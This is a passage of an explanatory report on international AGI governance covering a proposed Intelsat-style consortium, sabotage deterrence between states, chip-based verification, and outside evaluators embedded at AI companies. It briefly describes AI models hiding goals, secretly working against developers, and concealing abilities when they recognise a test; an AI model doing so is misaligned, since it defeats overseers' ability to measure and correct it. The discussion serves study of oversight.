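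Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, an international satellite network, as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but it chose to share one with its allies, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the process. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered the world by 1969 and had a near-monopoly for more than a decade.

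Members invested money, received a share of the returns and had free access to the technology. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and under the first agreement its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes beyond the US share, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. After 60 days without agreement, the further votes needed for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

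The research organisation Forethought turned this into a proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as unfinished. Nine countries would found an "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies, and its members would ban training frontier models outside the project.

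The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing its goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but each founder's leaders could shut down all of the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, so that no country could take the AGI for itself.

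Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a small share of ownership and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stop training frontier models. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. This would change the incentive to race for outsiders as well as members, although a country that expected AGI to make it dominant might accept the loss of trade.

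The main alternatives differ in how many racers they leave and who has control:

| Arrangement | Remaining race | Who has control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Between companies and between countries | Several companies and their governments | Pressure to hurry remains |
| American government project | Between countries | One government | One country could dominate the rest |
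| Intelsat for AGI | With any capable country that stays out | The United States, with limits set by its allies | China may not join |
| United Nations project | None, if every capable country joins | Many governments, including authoritarian ones | Agreement is unlikely |

Forethought tentatively prefers the consortium but worries that it would make decisions slowly and concentrate power. Merging projects would reduce the risk from racing but increase the risk that somebody misuses the only AGI. If a merger cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 8%, it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by less than 12 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, so limits on the consortium's strongest member are very important.

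Those limits may not hold. The kill switches and shared encryption are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but American forces would still be much closer to half of the data centres than anyone else's. The founding agreement would also be temporary, like Intelsat's, which members renegotiated in the early 1970s, capping the American vote at 40%. Forethought would allow up to five years after AGI arrives to reach a permanent agreement, by which time the project's leading member might no longer need to bargain.

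The project could also speed up AI at first. Forethought wants it to train models on three or ten times as much computing power as companies otherwise would, so that it has a large enough lead to pause later. That makes sense if the project does pause. But if China or another competitor responded by spending more, the project would intensify the race its members hoped to end.

Intelsat was easier to set up in some ways. Satellites had less military importance than AGI is likely to have, and governments controlled the rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips. But the United States now depends on other countries for chips and the machines that make them. Its allies therefore have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, which could get them a better deal but slow the negotiations.

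A less drastic option would keep the companies separate but let investors and governments around the world buy shares in them. A country without a frontier developer would then gain something whichever company won. This would soften competition between countries more than between the companies, whose managers would still want to be first.

### Threatening the leader

Racing is also less worthwhile if rivals can stop the leader before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb data centres.

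The rivals have a reason to do this whether they expect the project to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, one state may be able to dominate them, and if it fails, an AI outside human control may threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so they believe this deterrence already exists. No treaty or world government has to enforce it, because each state acts to protect itself.

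Deterrence can fail even if every part of it is fairly reliable. Rivals must notice the project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk the consequences. Suppose building a superintelligence costs a state 20 units and success is worth 100. If each of the three conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding, the rivals stop the project 73% of the time, and the state still expects to gain about 7 by trying. At 95% for each condition, they stop it 86% of the time, and the state expects to lose about 6.

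Visible progress is the condition most likely to weaken as AI improves. Better algorithms are much easier to hide than large data centres, and recursive self-improvement might leave rivals only weeks to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend spying and more transparency about data centres. But in Tan's model, transparency can be dangerous because a state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe AGI of its own. That state could instead sabotage the leader, but the threat of sabotage might make the leader hide its work and hurry to finish.

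Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A state could restore a damaged model from a copy, spread its computing power over many sites or move it underground. The threat of sabotage is strongest while frontier training depends on a few large data centres. If superintelligence became possible on ordinary hardware, rivals might not know what to attack.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war apply here too, and the threat of sabotage deters rivals only if they believe it. The history is mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

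Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states announce in advance how they would respond to each step, starting with mild measures, and put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both proposals could make sabotage less likely to escalate. But states would still have to agree on what counts as an attempt at dominance, even though ordinary commercial research might also lead to it. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting these thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution.

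More rivals make deterrence stronger, since any of them could stop the leader, but they also make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose each state has a 2% chance per year of mistakenly attacking any given rival's project. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is then 4% with two states and 33% with five. MAIM also gives a careful leader no special protection, because rivals may fear a well-controlled superintelligence as much as an uncontrolled one. A leader that wants to avoid sabotage may therefore have to share control of its project, which would make the project more like the joint ones described above.

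### How the number of developers affects each mechanism

| Mechanism | One dominant developer | A few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | It has little reason to sign | Works best if all sign before anyone is far ahead | Each gains more by signing, but one refusal can block it |
| Liability with collateral | Works only if a government can still overrule the developer | Works well under one legal system, if the possible harm is limited | Small companies may be unable to provide collateral |
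| Pigouvian matchmaker | There is nobody to pair it with | Exclusion from future deals is a strong threat | Secret deals are harder to notice |
| Joint international project | Other countries could gain some control over it | Ends the race if every serious competitor joins | Members must also stop or win over many outsiders |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Works only if another state can still sabotage it | Works best between two or three states that can watch each other | Small projects are hard to find, and mistaken attacks become more likely |

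## Checking that competitors keep an agreement

A country that joined an international AGI project could still train a rival system in secret, and a company that promised to slow down could keep working at full speed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well its members can check on each other. Good enough checks can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

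### How likely detection has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a developer gets 3 if both are careful, 1 if both hurry, and 4 if it hurries past a careful rival. Suppose developers A and B both promise to be careful, but each will hurry too if it catches the other cheating. If A cheats, it gets 1 if B notices in time and 4 otherwise. If B notices in time with probability *q*, A can expect 4 − 3*q* from cheating. When *q* is above one third, this is less than the 3 A gets if both keep their promises.

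Above that level, neither developer gains by cheating a rival that keeps its word. Each should still hurry if it expects the other to hurry, so the bad equilibrium, in which both hurry, remains. But a developer that trusts its rival to be careful can now rationally be careful too, even though AGI is worth as much as before and no court fines cheaters.

More generally, keeping an agreement pays when the chance of detection is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). Here *G* is what a cheat gains if nobody notices, and *L* is what it loses if it is caught, including any penalty and the benefits of the agreement:

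| Gain if nobody notices | Loss of 2 if caught | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% | 50% |

If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, *G* is very large, and even excellent inspectors may not deter cheating. *L* might also be small, because nobody may be able to punish a developer that already has AGI.

Inspectors also have to find a secret project before it is finished. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 72% chance of catching a project that takes a year. If faster AI research cuts the project to three months, the chance falls to 27%.

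### From two parties to twenty

Two countries can inspect each other directly. If twenty countries inspected each other, each would have to inspect nineteen others, for a total of 380 inspections. A shared agency would need only twenty inspections, but every member would have to trust it.

Suppose each party has a 5% chance of trying to cheat in a given year and inspectors catch 90% of attempts. The chance that at least one party cheats unnoticed is 1% with two parties and nearly 10% with twenty. Inspectors would have to catch 99% of attempts to reduce the chance to 1% with twenty parties.

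False alarms also become more common with more parties. If inspectors wrongly accuse 3% of honest parties each year, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 6% with two parties and 46% with twenty. A false accusation could end the agreement if the other members responded by racing. More suspicious inspectors would catch more cheats but would probably also raise more false alarms.

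As with nuclear weapons, the job is much easier if only a few of the twenty could build the dangerous technology at all.

### Watching chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for verification start with the chips. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, in a form that an inspector could later retrieve. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how they had produced those snapshots. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

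An inspector would only need to examine a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Later research added other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten of them by how much they require from the suspected country. Some need little or no access, some need the country's permission, and some need rules about the chips themselves. The main options have different weaknesses:

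| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it exposes | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Large sites and unexplained purchases | What the chips are doing, and small sites | How much computing power a country has | Satellites have monitored arms treaties for decades |
| Checking chip locations | Chips that have left their declared site | What the chips are doing | Where the data centres are | Early tools, but no AI agreement uses them |
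| Records of training computation | Forbidden training on known chips | Work on unknown chips | Possibly models, data and methods | Mostly research |
| Inspections | False declarations about known sites | Hidden sites, and changes between visits | Equipment and security arrangements | Routine for civilian nuclear sites |
| Reports by staff | Secret projects and false records | Projects with few, loyal staff | Anything the employee knows | Informal, with no system between rival states |

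Inspectors can check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of that computer. This could show that a chip was not in a forbidden country, but not whether it was training a forbidden model. A list of locations could also help an enemy choose targets, which matters if states threaten to bomb each other's data centres.

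*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how to find out what chips are doing. The institute favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper suggests that inspectors could rule out data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. But developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so small data centres may not remain safe to ignore. Switching off all the larger ones would be easy to check but would also stop much useful work, so Scher and Thiergart look for ways to let chips do permitted work while preventing large training runs.

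Harack and colleagues propose a way to check compliance without either side revealing its secrets. Special hardware in each data centre could keep a coded record of the chips' work, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified could repeat a sample of that work to see whether the results matched. If the separate data centre reported only whether they matched, neither side would learn how the other's models worked. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years.

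*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), another assessment in which RAND took part that month, separates the tasks of checking the declared uses of chips, finding undeclared uses and finding hidden data centres. It proposes six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and reports by staff. A cheat might have to defeat several layers at once, provided the layers do not share a weakness. Much of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined opponents. No AI agreement between states yet requires any of it.

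Staff could report violations that monitoring devices would miss, but this is reliable only while projects need many people. If each of 500 employees has an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 20 people, that chance falls to 18%.

Employees also need protection. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, apparently over information they had shared during an outside collaboration on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi worries that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others.

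### What embedded evaluators can see

Monitoring chips can show that a company is training a large model, but not whether it is checking that model for hidden goals. An evaluator embedded in the company could find out, and could work with several competitors without revealing one's secrets to another. Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised evaluators the same access as an employee in September 2026, and Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise.

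On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

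Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) itself lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic admits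 that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI tested a more restricted arrangement before it made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not say what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards,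 but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI agreed to four more assessments on 16 November:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
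| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results on internal models stay private |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

These investigations could be valuable, but Zvi argues that they give evaluators far less access than an employee has. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what a rival would most want to know before slowing down. All three fired researchers see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

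### Who can act on the findings

Evaluators can criticise a company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was that the report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report, so readers can see whether the company's reasoning has improved.

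But METR cannot stop a training run, and its published findings may leave out what a rival most needs to know. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning, and approved which non-public information it could disclose. A rival reading such a report has to judge whether missing information was withheld to protect a trade secret or to conceal a violation of the agreement.

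A government could use findings to penalise companies. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative blog Hot Air, reports that Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a dangerous model's release and its use or further training inside the company. The article objects that many AI safety organisations have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so their people would end up controlling its rivals. METR has criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR is willing to displease the company. Still, competitors would be more likely to trust the evaluators if no single company chose or paid them.

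Legal requirements can also produce paperwork that means little. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California law, separate from the one it uses for its own decisions. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game.

An evaluator that works for several developers would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, they searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it will have more to protect as its access grows.

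### What an agreement would measure

Inspectors can check a limit only if everyone agrees on what it covers. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. For example, to check a waiting period, evaluators need to see what each new model is doing inside the company, while to check a limit on training computation, they need to count operations.

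Training computation is the easiest of these to measure from outside, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But a fixed limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result halves each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the limit was set.

A lower threshold would cover efficient models but also more companies. David Sacks claims that Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article, repeats this claim and puts frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. No independent source has confirmed Sacks's account of the lobbying. He argues that a start-up that adapted a freely available model above the lower threshold would presumably face all the same rules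 as Anthropic. A law could avoid this by counting only the computation that the start-up adds, but it would then exempt a company that made an existing model much more dangerous with little added computation.

Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, would register many of the efficiency gains that a limit on computation misses. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and lower values mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70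 but does not know what they will be.

Companies cannot simply compare these scores, because their models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and averages 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. Another splits the same text into 800 tokens and averages 0.95, for a total of 760. The second model predicts the whole text better because its total is lower, but its average looks worse. Dividing each total by the number of characters would solve this problem, and an embedded evaluator could test every company's model on the same secret text. But the results would still depend on the text chosen, since a model trained mostly on computer code would do better on code than on novels.

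Pachocki acknowledges two more serious problems. Training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still make progress. The score also has an unknown minimum, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. If the minimum were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 would close 13% of the remaining gap, while one from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of it. The same small step could therefore matter far more near the minimum, where developers would have the most reason to argue over measurements.

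Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, more directly measure what people want to limit. But a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that an international agreement would also involve certifying evaluations. One state would have to convince another that it had run the agreed tests properly and was using the same model it had tested.
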